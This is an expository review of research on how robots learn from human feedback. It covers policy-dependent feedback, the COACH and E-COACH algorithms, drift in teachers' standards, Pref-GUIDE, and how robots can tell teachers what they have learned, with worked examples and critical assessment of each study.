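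One way to tell whether a teacher has stopped giving feedback out of satisfaction or fatigue is to make the learner worse again. A satisfied teacher should resume giving feedback, while a tired one should stay quiet. Something like this happened by accident in Minecraft when the agent forgot part of what it had learned. Feedback increased and then nearly stopped, which suggests that satisfaction was at least part of the reason. However, the trainers were two of the researchers, who were unusually invested in the agent's success.

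In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) analysed 79 students who taught TAMER to play Tetris. One version of the agent always made the move it predicted the trainer would like best. A second was designed to choose worse moves when the trainer gave feedback less often. A third also made bad moves, but these depended on how often someone else had given feedback rather than on its own trainer's feedback.

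Feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the full groups. The researchers then looked only at people who had trained a reasonably good agent, since a deliberate mistake is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly anyway. Among them, the ten whose agents responded to a lack of feedback gave somewhat more feedback than the 16 whose agents always tried their best. The difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), so the experiment weakly supports satisfaction as the explanation and doesn't rule out fatigue.

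The extra feedback didn't improve learning. Across all trainers, the agents that never deliberately misbehaved learned to clear more lines. Knox and colleagues suggest that the bad moves gave the learner examples it didn't need, or that annoyed trainers gave worse feedback.

In another experiment, the same researchers told some people that they were teaching an agent and others that they were critiquing a recording. Both groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents performed similarly, although the researchers had expected the teachers to cut back sharply once the agent seemed good enough. Tapering may therefore reflect how people react to good performance more than a deliberate teaching plan.

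Algorithms can allow for some of this. SABL, an earlier method that MacGlashan and colleagues discuss, can estimate how often a particular trainer gives praise or criticism. *Learning Something from Nothing* argues that a good algorithm also has to account for changes in a trainer's strategy, because people tend to give more neutral feedback over time. Both approaches still need a way to tell what the person is reacting to.

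### COACH: using feedback as an advantage

If feedback resembles an advantage, as MacGlashan and colleagues argue, it should change as the learner improves. Suppose a robot can choose between three actions with long-term values of 1, 5 and 10. If it almost always chooses one of them, its policy's value is close to that action's value, and the advantages are as follows.

| Usual action | Advantage of worst (1) | Advantage of middle (5) | Advantage of best (10) |
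|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | +4 | +9 |
| Middle | −4 | 0 | +5 |
| Best | −9 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action receives +4 from a teacher watching a poor learner and −5 from a teacher watching a good one, although its value is 5 in both cases. The best action receives +9 at first and close to zero once the robot has adopted it. The advantage model therefore predicts both the change of sign in the dog experiment and that praise tapers off. It also predicts stronger feedback for larger improvements, which MacGlashan and colleagues call differential feedback.

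Their algorithm is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The actor is a policy controlled by a set of adjustable numbers, θ. The critic estimates the value V of each state and calculates whether the latest step went better or worse than expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

With accurate values, δ equals the advantage on average. COACH removes the critic and uses the person's feedback f instead:

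θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The learning rate α sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to adjust θ to make the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and criticism moves it the other way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for how often the robot takes each action. Otherwise, an action chosen nine times in ten would have far more influence than one chosen once in ten, because the teacher would rate it more often.

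This has a useful consequence for biased teachers. Averaged over the robot's choices in one state, the update is proportional to

Σ ∇π(s, a) × f(s, a)

Adding two points to every rating adds 2 × Σ∇π(s, a) to this sum. The probabilities always total 1, so their gradients total 0 and the extra points cancel out. If Ana, the teacher who always scored two points too high, rated every action, her extra points would not change the average update, but a bias towards fast movements would.

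Real teachers respond late and don't respond to everything. COACH handles both problems with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions:

e ← λe + ∇π(s₍ₜ₋d₎, a₍ₜ₋d₎) / π(s₍ₜ₋d₎, a₍ₜ₋d₎)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

Here d is the assumed delay in time steps, and λ controls how quickly the trace fades. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and the researchers set d to 6, a delay of 0.198 seconds. That is at the short end of the usual human delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, but the trace also gives some credit to earlier actions. With λ at 0.95, an action's weight halves in about 0.45 seconds.

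The trainer could also give a special reward of +4, for which λ was 0.9999. With that value, an action's weight takes nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reinforce a long sequence of behaviour. The right delay varies with the trainer and the task. Arumugam and colleagues used a delay of just over a second in Minecraft.

### The TurtleBot trial

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could drive forwards or backwards, turn either way or stay still. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to send +1, +4 or −1, and could not see the image features the robot based its decisions on.

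Using COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours that the trainer attempted, each in less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. Three were fairly direct: following a pink ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when it was far away but backing off when it was near. For the other two, the trainer combined simpler skills. To make the robot go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach each object and then turn away. To teach the robot to find the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder, and gave +4 for the whole sequence.

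TAMER learned the three direct behaviours but failed at the two combined ones. It also tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones, so the trainer had to repeat them. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated one cause with a simple example:

1. They taught the robot to stay still near the ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a large one.
2. They taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder.
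3. They showed it both objects, and it correctly stayed still.
4. They gave it one small reward for staying, and it drove forward.

The trainer meant the small reward as praise, but TAMER treated it as a rating of the action. Suppose TAMER had learned to predict a rating of 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A single reward of 1 for staying then lowers the prediction for staying, and if that prediction falls below 3, the robot drives forward. In COACH, any positive feedback, however small, makes the action more likely.

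The same thing can happen when a teacher's praise naturally tapers off. In the three-action example, the best action always has the highest advantage, so TAMER could still choose correctly if its predictions were up to date. But it updates a prediction only when the teacher gives feedback relevant to it. The middle action might keep its old prediction of +4 while weaker praise lowers the best action's prediction below that. TAMER skips the update when there is no feedback, so silence would be safer for it than faint praise.

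The trial showed that COACH could work on a physical robot with fast decisions and noisy images. It was a weaker test of whether ordinary people can use COACH, because the only trainer was a co-author who deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for. The researchers also wrote the image features by hand and reported no repeated trials or success rates.

### When COACH should converge

The word "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a mathematical argument with four premises:

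1. The teacher wants the robot to do well at a fixed task. Its performance, ρ, is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a fixed starting point.
2. A known theorem gives the direction in which to change θ to improve performance fastest: Σd(s)Σ∇π(s, a)Q(s, a). The first sum is over states and the second over actions, and d(s) is how often the policy visits a state, with later visits discounted.
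3. The robot visits states in proportion to d(s) and chooses actions at random with the probabilities in its policy.
4. For each action, the teacher's average feedback equals Q(s, a) minus some amount that is the same for every action in that state. The advantage meets this condition because it subtracts V(s).

If all four hold, the average update points in the direction of improvement. COACH then approaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might be much better.

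The fourth premise is hard to meet, because a teacher has to know the robot's policy to give exact advantages. In practice, the teacher estimates the policy by watching the robot. Random errors in that estimate can average out, since the premise concerns only average feedback. But a teacher who consistently overestimates the robot in some situations may push it towards the wrong policy.

Simple buttons also can't express the size of an advantage. If a teacher gives +1 for every improvement, a robot that usually takes the worst of the three actions gets the same praise for the middle action as for the best. The robot could still learn the best action, because once it settles on the middle one, a policy-dependent teacher would praise only the best. The proof doesn't cover such coarse feedback, however, so success would depend on the teacher noticing that the robot's behavior has changed.

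Arumugam and colleagues set aside the third premise by having their agent always take the most probable action, because random choices would have made its behaviour hard for a person to judge. They also found that the original COACH could make one action so probable that no amount of feedback would change the agent's choice. Their version adds a term that keeps the probabilities closer together, so a few judgements are enough to change which action is most likely.

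### Discounting and E-COACH

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues found another problem with the third premise. The theorem gives less weight to states the robot reaches later, but COACH weights an update at step ten the same as one at the start. COACH can therefore value future rewards as much as immediate ones, even in tasks where future rewards are worth less.

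Their example has five states in a row, with the robot starting in the middle. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. If the discount factor γ is 0.5, going left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which is less than the 10 for going right. But if the teacher's feedback is simply the reward for each step, COACH compares the undiscounted totals, 14 and 10, and learns to go left. The two directions are equally good at γ = 0.6, and going left is better only when γ is higher than that.

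Shah and colleagues' version, E-COACH, divides experience into episodes and counts the steps in each. It uses the update

θ ← θ + α × γᵗ × f × e

where t is the number of steps since the episode began. With γ = 0.9, feedback after ten steps has about 35% as much weight as feedback at the start. E-COACH also clears the trace at the beginning of each episode but doesn't let it fade during one.

They analysed three kinds of teacher:

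| Type of feedback | What the teacher gives | Why E-COACH should work |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The task's immediate reward | The trace links each action to all the discounted rewards that follow |
| Policy | 1 if the action matches the teacher's target policy, otherwise 0 | Matching the target every time earns the most approval |
| Advantage | How much better the action is than the current policy | Later advantages average to zero, so each action gets credit for its own |

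For reward and advantage feedback, the average update is the same as in REINFORCE, an older algorithm with known convergence results. These guarantee that E-COACH reaches a local optimum or a saddle point, where the policy stops improving even though some nearby policies are better and others worse. The researchers cite evidence that people don't usually teach with reward feedback, so that case may matter less in practice.

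The result for policy feedback is more conditional because the proof assumes that E-COACH's policy gets within a distance δ of one that earns the most approval. If it does, its performance on the real task falls short of the best by at most W × δ, where W is the largest magnitude among the possible values from the starting state. E-COACH might not get that close, because it can stop at a local optimum or saddle point.

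The proof also sums approval over an endless run, which matters if the task stops at a goal. If the target policy reaches the goal in three steps and γ is 0.9, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A robot that goes back and forth forever, with approval at every other step, earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26. This is another positive reward cycle. The proof works if approval effectively continues after the goal, but a person would have no obvious reason to keep pressing the button.

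Shah and colleagues compared E-COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns long-term values, on a 10-by-10 grid. They ran each learner ten times for 150 episodes with each of three kinds of feedback. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three. TAMER did badly with reward feedback, as expected from an algorithm that looks only one step ahead, and had difficulty with advantage feedback. There is no proof to support Q-learning's success with advantage feedback, because the feedback changes as Q-learning's policy changes.

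The original COACH may be less flawed than the five-state example suggests when the teacher actually gives advantages as feedback, because advantages already account for discounting. Shah and colleagues accept that COACH should converge in this case, although they write in their abstract that it can behave suboptimally with all three types of feedback.

Their theorems for E-COACH also assume that the teacher follows one of the three rules consistently. They don't cover a teacher who gives advantages at first and then switches to marking actions right or wrong, or one who rates only some actions. The guarantee doesn't apply to people who give feedback as Huang and colleagues' participants did, leaving some actions unrated and leaning towards praise, even if E-COACH sometimes works well with them.

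### Corrections to good and bad robots

A robot's past behaviour also affects how people physically correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it tried to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half.

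The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Predictable motion took an efficient path to the hole, legible motion exaggerated the path to make the destination clear early, and illegible motion first headed somewhere else. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it was following a script.

They expected people to trust the competent robot more and give it longer to succeed. The opposite happened with predictable and legible motion. For predictable motion, people first corrected the competent robot with 14% of its path left on average, compared with 5% for the incompetent one. For legible motion the figures were 16% and 4%. Competence also affected which attempts people corrected:

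| Robot | Failures people did not correct | Successes people corrected needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| Competent | 2.8% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more from the competent robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Legibility had no significant effect on whether people correctly judged when to intervene. With only ten people for each combination of competence and motion, the study could have missed a modest effect.

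The advantage model fits the table well, although the researchers didn't test it. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that a policy's value is its success rate. A failure has an advantage of −0.25 for the incompetent robot and −0.75 for the competent one. If people react more strongly to larger disappointments, they should miss fewer failures by the competent robot, and they did. A success has an advantage of +0.75 for the incompetent robot and +0.25 for the competent one, which may help explain why people interrupted more of the competent robot's successes.

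Growing fatigue is another possible explanation, but the evidence points against it. People supervising the incompetent robot had three times as many failures to correct, yet participants missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second. The evidence about timing is weaker than the evidence about missed corrections because the researchers treated every correction in the timing analysis as independent, although many came from the same people. They acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the statistical significance.

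These results matter for robots that treat a lack of correction as approval. Wang and colleagues advise more caution about doing this with a competent robot, because they report that 7.1% of its uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 4.1% for the incompetent one. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their other results. The incompetent robot was due to fail in 75% of attempts, and people missed 11.3% of those failures, so about 26% of its uncorrected attempts should have been failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the competent robot. By this calculation, silence is a much less reliable sign of approval when the robot is bad at the task and has the most to learn.

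## Feedback whose standard shifts over time

Drift, unlike policy-dependent feedback, doesn't reverse when the learner gets worse. Whether a robot should go along with a change depends on what has changed. Suppose a robot lays the table for a family:

| What has changed | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | A child learns to walk, and the parents want the knives in the middle of the table instead of beside the plates | Follow the change and drop old feedback about knives |
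| The standard | A parent used to accept a fork anywhere to the left of the plate and now rejects a crooked one | Follow the change but keep old comparisons |
| The use of the scale | A parent now gives a 6 to tables that used to get an 8, but likes them just as much | Correct for the change |
| The teacher's picture of the robot | One parent teaches the robot where the mugs go, and the other, who missed the lesson, teaches it again | Correct the picture by showing what it has learned |

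When a parent raises their standard for a well-set table, their old comparisons remain valid because a straight fork was always better than a crooked one. Only the cutoff between good and bad has moved. If a parent instead repeats a lesson about mugs because their understanding of what the robot can do is out of date, their standard hasn't changed. The robot may wrongly conclude from the repetition that mugs matter more than anything else.

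To help tell these cases apart, the robot could show a parent recordings of two old tables and ask which is better, whether each is acceptable, and what score each deserves. A new goal can change which recording the parent prefers. A raised standard doesn't change that preference, but it makes some previously acceptable tables unacceptable. If the parent has only started using the scale differently, only the scores change. An outdated picture of the robot affects none of the answers. Noise can change any single answer, so the robot would need to ask about several recordings.

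A person's scores can fall because their goal has changed, their standard has risen or they are using the scale more harshly, so scores alone can't identify the cause. Each person in Yu and colleagues' study gave only one kind of feedback, so the data can't show which of these changes caused the shifts between sessions.

### The price of adapting quickly

To follow a changing standard, a robot has to let old feedback fade. The simplest way is a running average. Let m be the robot's estimate of the rating that some behaviour earns, and f the latest rating:

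m ← m + α × (f − m)

The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that each new rating closes. TAMER's update in the button-pressing example had this form, with α = 0.2.

A running average of the ratings lags behind a shifting standard and keeps some of the noise in each rating.

Suppose the teacher's standard moves by v with every rating, and the robot's estimate of it lags by L. Each update closes a fraction α of this gap, and then the standard moves by v again. The gap stops changing when αL = v, so the lag settles at v/α.

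The latest rating has weight α in the average, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. If each rating has independent noise with variance σ², the estimate's noise variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, or ασ²/(2 − α).

The table below compares the two step sizes for v = 0.01 and σ = 1. Its last column combines lag and noise into one typical error, the square root of the sum of the squared lag and the variance.

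| Step size α | Lag | Variance from noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.333 | 0.58 |

The larger step cuts the lag to a fifth but more than doubles the total error, because noise matters much more than drift in this example. The best step size is about 0.07. The larger step beats the smaller one only if the standard moves by more than about 0.054 per rating.

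The speed v is how far the teacher's standard moves between ratings. If the standard moves at the same pace but the teacher rates only one action in ten, v rises to 0.1. The typical error is then 1.03 for α = 0.1 and 0.61 for α = 0.5, so the larger step is better. A robot whose teacher rates rarely therefore has to rely more on each rating, even though the ratings are noisy.

A plain average of all past ratings is the worst choice when the standard shifts. After 1,000 ratings, the average has almost no noise, but it lags the current standard by about 5 points, and the lag keeps growing.

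The same trade-off applies if the standard jumps once and then stays fixed. With α = 0.1, the estimate takes seven ratings to close half the gap to the new standard and 22 to close 90% of it. With α = 0.5, it takes one rating to close half the gap and four to close 90%.

### Preferences that switch

If preferences stay fixed for long periods and then switch, a robot could keep its estimate unchanged until someone corrects it. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) analysed this approach for agents that store each user's preferences as written notes. An agent can learn a preference by asking before it acts or by being corrected afterwards.

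Liang and colleagues consider T tasks during which a person's preferences switch at most K times. They prove that if an agent ignores feedback after acting, its expected number of errors grows in proportion to T, even with only one switch. An agent that updates its notes after the first error following each switch makes at most K errors.

Suppose a person wants tea every morning until some day in the next 100, with each day equally likely, and coffee from then on. The person always asks for "my usual drink", so an agent that gets no feedback can't tell when the switch happens. Its best plan is to bring tea for the first 50 days and coffee for the rest. That plan gives an average of 25 wrong drinks, or 250 if the switch could come on any of 1,000 days, while an agent that accepts corrections brings one wrong drink in either case.

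The result depends on several assumptions:

- Preferences stay fixed between switches.
- The agent's notes leave it in no real doubt about what to do, so it asks nothing beforehand.
- The person corrects the agent whenever it makes a mistake.
- Each correction reveals the right action, and the agent applies it to every later task until the next switch.

The second assumption limits what the proof shows. An agent that asked about the drink every tenth morning, however sure it was, would discover the switch within ten days without any feedback after acting. The agent needs information that arrives even when it has no doubts. Corrections have the advantage of requiring no effort from the person on days when nothing is wrong.

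People often contradict themselves, so the assumption that corrections are always right is harder to defend. Replacing a note after one correction is like using a running average with α = 1, which has no lasting lag after a switch but keeps all the noise. If the person wrongly corrects one good action in 20, each mistaken correction replaces a correct note with a false one and leads to at least one real error. Errors would then grow in proportion to T again, though more slowly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't handle mistaken feedback.

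One study tested agents that learn users' preferences on simulated household tasks such as fetching a drink, with language models playing 40 users. After the agents had learned the users' preferences, the researchers inverted those preferences and gave the agents a chance to relearn. Agents that accepted corrections then succeeded in about 68% of new tasks. An agent that could only ask questions beforehand succeeded in 36%, which was worse than the 45% for an agent with no memory. The question-only agent rarely asked, because its notes already contained an outdated answer.

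Inverting everything at once is an extreme test. A family that moves its knives probably still wants its forks where they were. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) handles this kind of partial change, although it chooses between chatbot answers and doesn't control a robot. When its error in predicting a user's rating is larger than its recent errors for that user, PEARL raises its uncertainty about the features involved in the prediction. It then tries more alternatives involving those features and doesn't change its other estimates.

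In a test with 1,500 users and 21 language models, PEARL scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. The researchers created the drift by flipping some users' preferences. The test therefore shows that selective forgetting works when only part of a population or a preference changes, but it doesn't measure how often real people change in this way.

PEARL also faces the trade-off between lag and noise. The latest error has a 70% weight in its running average of errors, so the average rises after a single bad prediction, whether the user's preference changed or the rating was a mistake. The system raised its uncertainty in about 40% of interactions, which is far too often for every increase to reflect a new preference.

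### GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE

A robot could also avoid comparing ratings from different times. Pref-GUIDE does this, using data from *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system that didn't. In the GUIDE study, 50 people watched agents learn three video games: bowling, finding treasure in a partly hidden maze, and chasing an opponent through a maze. They rated the agent continuously by hovering the mouse over a window. GUIDE shifted the ratings back one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the game's own reward.

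While the person was rating, GUIDE also trained a network to predict the ratings. The network then replaced the person so that the agent could keep learning. In the two maze games, agents trained with GUIDE had success rates up to 30% higher than those of the same learner without human feedback.

The network learns a single fixed function from situation and action to rating, which is a problem if the person's standard changes. Suppose that in minute 2 a person gives 0.7 to an agent that explores the maze and 0.3 to one that stands still. By minute 9 the person expects more, and gives 0.5 for heading straight to the treasure and 0.1 for exploring. If most of the exploring happened early, the network will predict a rating near 0.7 for exploring and only 0.5 for heading to the treasure. These predictions will then encourage the agent to explore when it should be finishing the task.

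*Pref-GUIDE* keeps the phase with the person unchanged and replaces the network that takes over afterwards:

1. Take ten ratings in a row, which cover five seconds. Each rating belongs to a short clip of three images and the agent's actions.
2. Compare every clip in this window with every other, which makes 45 pairs. The clip with the higher rating wins.
3. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, call the pair a tie.
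4. Move the window along and repeat.
5. Fit a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, using one model for each person.

This is the individual version. The voting version adds two steps:

6. Have all 50 reward models compare each pair of clips. Average and normalize their votes to get a label between 0 and 1, so that a narrow majority counts for less than a large one.
7. Train a new reward model on these labels, and use it to go on training the agent.

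In the maze example, the comparison from minute 2 shows that exploring is better than standing still, and the one from minute 9 shows that heading to the treasure is better than exploring. Together they rank the three behaviors correctly, although the person's ratings for exploring fell by 0.6 in between. Even a drop of a whole point over ten minutes would change ratings by only about 0.008 within a window, far less than the margin for a tie.

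Pref-GUIDE therefore corrects for changes in how someone uses the scale. It also handles a raised standard, because it uses only the order of the ratings. But it can't follow a changed goal. If a person first prefers knives beside the plates and later prefers them in the middle of the table, the early and late windows contradict each other, and Pref-GUIDE gives them equal weight.

The researchers tested the method by training agents for another 15 minutes in the bowling game and 50 minutes in the maze games. They reported results separately for the 15 people who scored best on a set of cognitive tests, because GUIDE had worked better with these people's feedback.

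| Feedback from | Individual version | Voting version |
|---|---|---|
| The top 15 people | Beat GUIDE in all three games | Best results in all three games |
| All 50 people | Slightly below GUIDE in the treasure game | Best results in all three games |

In both maze games, the voting version even beat a detailed reward designed by experts. It did about as well with all 50 people as with the top 15.

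The individual version's poor result in the treasure game shows a limit of comparing ratings within the same five-second window. This corrects for slow changes in a person's standard, but not for careless ratings. Voting evens out careless ratings and works well when everyone wants the same thing, as in a treasure hunt, but not when a family disagrees about where the mugs should go.

The researchers also removed the main parts of the individual version one at a time, using feedback from the top 15 people. Performance dropped when they compared ratings across the whole session instead of within short windows, and when they counted every small difference as a preference.

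### Drift or noise?

The main evidence for drift in *Pref-GUIDE* is that people gave similar clips different ratings. The researchers used an image network to place similar clips near each other on a map, and coloured each clip by its rating. Consistent ratings would have given neighbouring clips similar colours. The colours showed no clear pattern in the maze games, and the inconsistency was less obvious in bowling.

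For one person, the researchers also chose eight clips from each game and paired each with the most similar clip at least 100 steps (about 50 seconds) away. The clips in each pair looked nearly identical but had very different ratings.

The ratings were inconsistent, but this doesn't show that they drifted, because noise would produce the same result. If people's standards were drifting, two ratings of similar clips should differ more the further apart in time they were made, and most of the changes should go in the same direction. The researchers deliberately left out pairs that were close together in time, so their examples can't show whether distant pairs differ more than close ones.

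In the running-average example, a drift of 0.01 per rating adds up to a change of 1 over 100 ratings. A few pairs of ratings aren't enough to detect this change because, with σ = 1, noise alone makes the difference between two ratings vary with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Averaging the change over 50 separate pairs would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.2, so a drift of 1 would stand out clearly.

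The mismatched ratings may have other explanations. A person may have judged a turn in the maze by what the agent did just before, which may not show in a clip of only three images. The agent was also improving during the session, so the person may have been giving policy-dependent feedback.

The drop in performance without windows is better evidence that time matters. If every rating had independent noise, ratings from distant moments would be just as comparable as ratings from the same five seconds. But this result doesn't show a lasting change either, because a person's attention or mood could wander and come back. The mouse may also contribute, since a pointer that moves smoothly or stays still makes neighbouring ratings similar whatever the person thinks.

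The results support comparing ratings given close together in time, whether or not drift explains those results. They come entirely from simulated games with fixed goals. The researchers also reused human ratings from the GUIDE experiment, so nobody watched or reacted to the agents that Pref-GUIDE later trained.

### Teachers who are learning about the robot

A teacher's feedback can also change because they are working out how the robot learns. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated kitchen robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, either for the situation in general or for a particular object. They could train Sophie for as long as they liked and were paid $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake the robot could then bake alone.

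Thomaz and colleagues expected people to give less feedback over time, as they had in several experiments described earlier. Instead, rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many people were giving about one reward per action. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. Sophie used Q-learning, so the effects of a reward often became visible only when she started again after a failure.

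This result doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which feedback tapered off. The reported trend leaves out the last quarter of training, when a satisfied teacher would be most likely to stop giving feedback, and the payment may have encouraged people to continue. But the result does show that feedback can increase because the teacher has gained confidence in the method, rather than because the robot is behaving better or worse.

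People's use of the object rewards changed too. Although the instructions described these rewards as feedback, many people used them as guidance about what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which could only have been a hint to pick it up. The learning algorithm treated object rewards like general ones, so the hints had no special effect. Many people noticed this and stopped giving hints.

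On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most people already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing well, so her improvement can't fully explain the imbalance. Some said they thought she would learn better from praise. Others may have stopped giving negative rewards because she seemed to ignore them.

Everyone in this experiment wanted the same cake throughout. The amount and purpose of their feedback changed because their understanding of Sophie changed. A robot that treated every reward as a judgement of its last action would misread both the early hints and the later increase in feedback.

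Teachers judge a robot's learning by what they can see, which may have little to do with how it learns. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers and sorts them by how closely the robot's learning was tied to the teaching. The scale runs from robots that never learn from the lesson to robots that update continuously.

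The robot's gaze, scripted movements and quick responses convinced teachers that it was learning when it wasn't. They exaggerated their demonstrations, changed their timing and put in extra effort that could not improve the robot. Teachers can also wrongly conclude that a robot isn't learning, because one that learns continuously may show no visible change for some time.

The evidence for this illusion comes mainly from three of the 20 papers that Dallas and colleagues took from the reference list of a single earlier article. They state that their work is not a systematic review. The evidence is enough to show that the illusion can happen, but not how common or strong it is.

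Drift is harder to measure when feedback also depends on how the robot behaves toward its teacher. A robot that starts looking at its teacher more attentively might receive different feedback the next day, even though neither its skills nor the teacher's wishes have changed.

### Telling the teacher what the robot knows

When several people teach a robot, even someone who understands exactly how it learns can be wrong about what it has learned so far. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, call this gap between the teacher's belief and the robot's actual knowledge teacher-model drift. In their example, on Monday one family member teaches a robot where the utensils go, and on Thursday another corrects the position of the mug. When the first returns, unaware of the correction, they teach the mug's position again.

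This matters most when the teacher chooses the comparisons. A robot that chooses its own doesn't know the answers in advance, so on average each comparison can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, which is one bit of information. A teacher knows the answers and can choose a comparison that rules out more. One that eliminates three quarters of the possibilities provides two bits.

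Suppose a robot starts with 16 equally likely ways to lay the table. While one parent is out, the other teaches it something that leaves only four. The absent parent still thinks there are 16, so Mirenzi and Admoni would measure the drift as

D = log₂(16 / 4) = 2 bits

The parent comes home and chooses a lesson that seems to rule out 12 of the 16 possibilities. If the robot has already ruled out those 12, it learns nothing. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that a lesson that seems to be worth b bits always gives the robot at least b − D bits, which in this case is zero. The lesson still brings the parent's picture of the robot up to date, because the parent now also expects four possibilities. The proof assumes that every lesson contains no errors and rules possibilities out permanently.

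Their remedy is for the robot to make an understanding statement before the lesson. It shows the teacher two tables and marks the one it has learned to prefer, such as a table with the cup to the right of the plate. This can update the teacher's picture without using up a lesson. They compare two ways to choose the statement:

- A mean statement summarizes the robot's current estimate and is the same whoever is teaching.
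- A ToM-2 statement depends on the teacher. The robot keeps a record of what each teacher has taught or been shown, and from the things it has learned, it picks the one that should correct the most in that teacher's picture.

ToM-2, or second-order theory of mind, means reasoning about what someone else thinks you think. With this kind of statement, the parent who taught the utensils would see something about the mug.

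In simulations, four teachers took turns of two rounds each. The number of rounds needed to reach a set level of learning grew in proportion to the number of features in the task, which ranged from 10 to 30. The last column applies the measured rates to a task with 20 features.

| Teaching method | Rounds per feature | Rounds for 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| The robot chooses the questions | about 1.6 | 32 |
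| Teachers choose and are always up to date | about 0.8 | 16 |
| Teachers choose and receive no statements | about 1.1 | 22 |
| Teachers choose and receive ToM-2 statements | about 0.95 | 19 |

Out-of-date teachers needed about six extra rounds, and ToM-2 statements eliminated about three of those. Mean statements helped with ten features, but with 20 or more they were no better than giving no statements. Even with teachers who received no statements, the robot learned faster than it did from its own questions, so the drift reduced the advantage of having a teacher choose but didn't remove it.

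The simulation favours ToM-2 statements in one respect, because the simulated teachers updated their pictures in the way the robot assumed, which made its record of those pictures exactly right. Real people may forget a lesson, misread a statement or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

To test the statements with people, Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 online participants teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person taught with no statements, with mean statements and with ToM-2 statements, in varying order. They took turns with a simulated co-teacher, whose lessons they couldn't see. They could see a picture of the correct table setting throughout.

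The robot's final estimate was closer to the correct one with ToM-2 statements than with mean statements or none. But this measure includes what the co-teacher taught, and the co-teacher always knew exactly what the robot had learned. The researchers therefore also measured how much the participants reduced regret in their own rounds. ToM-2 statements did better than no statements on this measure, but not significantly better than mean statements (p = 0.476).

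All of the effects were small. The largest was the improvement in the final estimate with ToM-2 statements compared with no statements, at 0.30 standard deviations of the within-participant differences. If these differences follow a bell curve, about 62 in 100 people would get a better result with ToM-2 statements than without any, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The study gives reasonable evidence that showing teachers what the robot has learned helps, but only weak evidence that people teach better when the robot tailors the message to them.

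Statements like these might also reveal that the teacher's goal has changed. If a robot shows that it has learned to put knives beside the plates, the parents of a toddler can object before it lays the table. The study couldn't test this because the correct table setting stayed the same while each person was teaching.

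## Deciding how far to trust contradictory feedback

Even a teacher with a fixed goal and an accurate understanding of the robot sometimes gives wrong answers, and a group of teachers will contradict one another. The robot must discount some of their feedback to avoid learning their mistakes, but discounting too much wastes their effort. How far it should trust the feedback depends largely on whether the errors are random.

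### Why random errors cancel out

Suppose people compare a clean press with a crooked one, and a share p of them prefers the clean press. Slips of attention then flip each answer with probability ε, whatever the clips show. A recorded answer favours the clean press if the person prefers it and doesn't slip, or prefers the crooked press and does slip. The share of such answers is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p + ε − 2pε

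With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the share is 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.36 = 0.74, so the majority is smaller but still favors the right option. Its distance from an even split falls from 0.40 to 0.24. In general, that distance is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so the majority still favors the right option as long as ε is below one half. At one half the answers contain no information, and above it the majority reverses.

Without slips, the majority of five answers is right 99.1% of the time. When slips flip a fifth of the answers, it takes 21 answers to reach the same accuracy.

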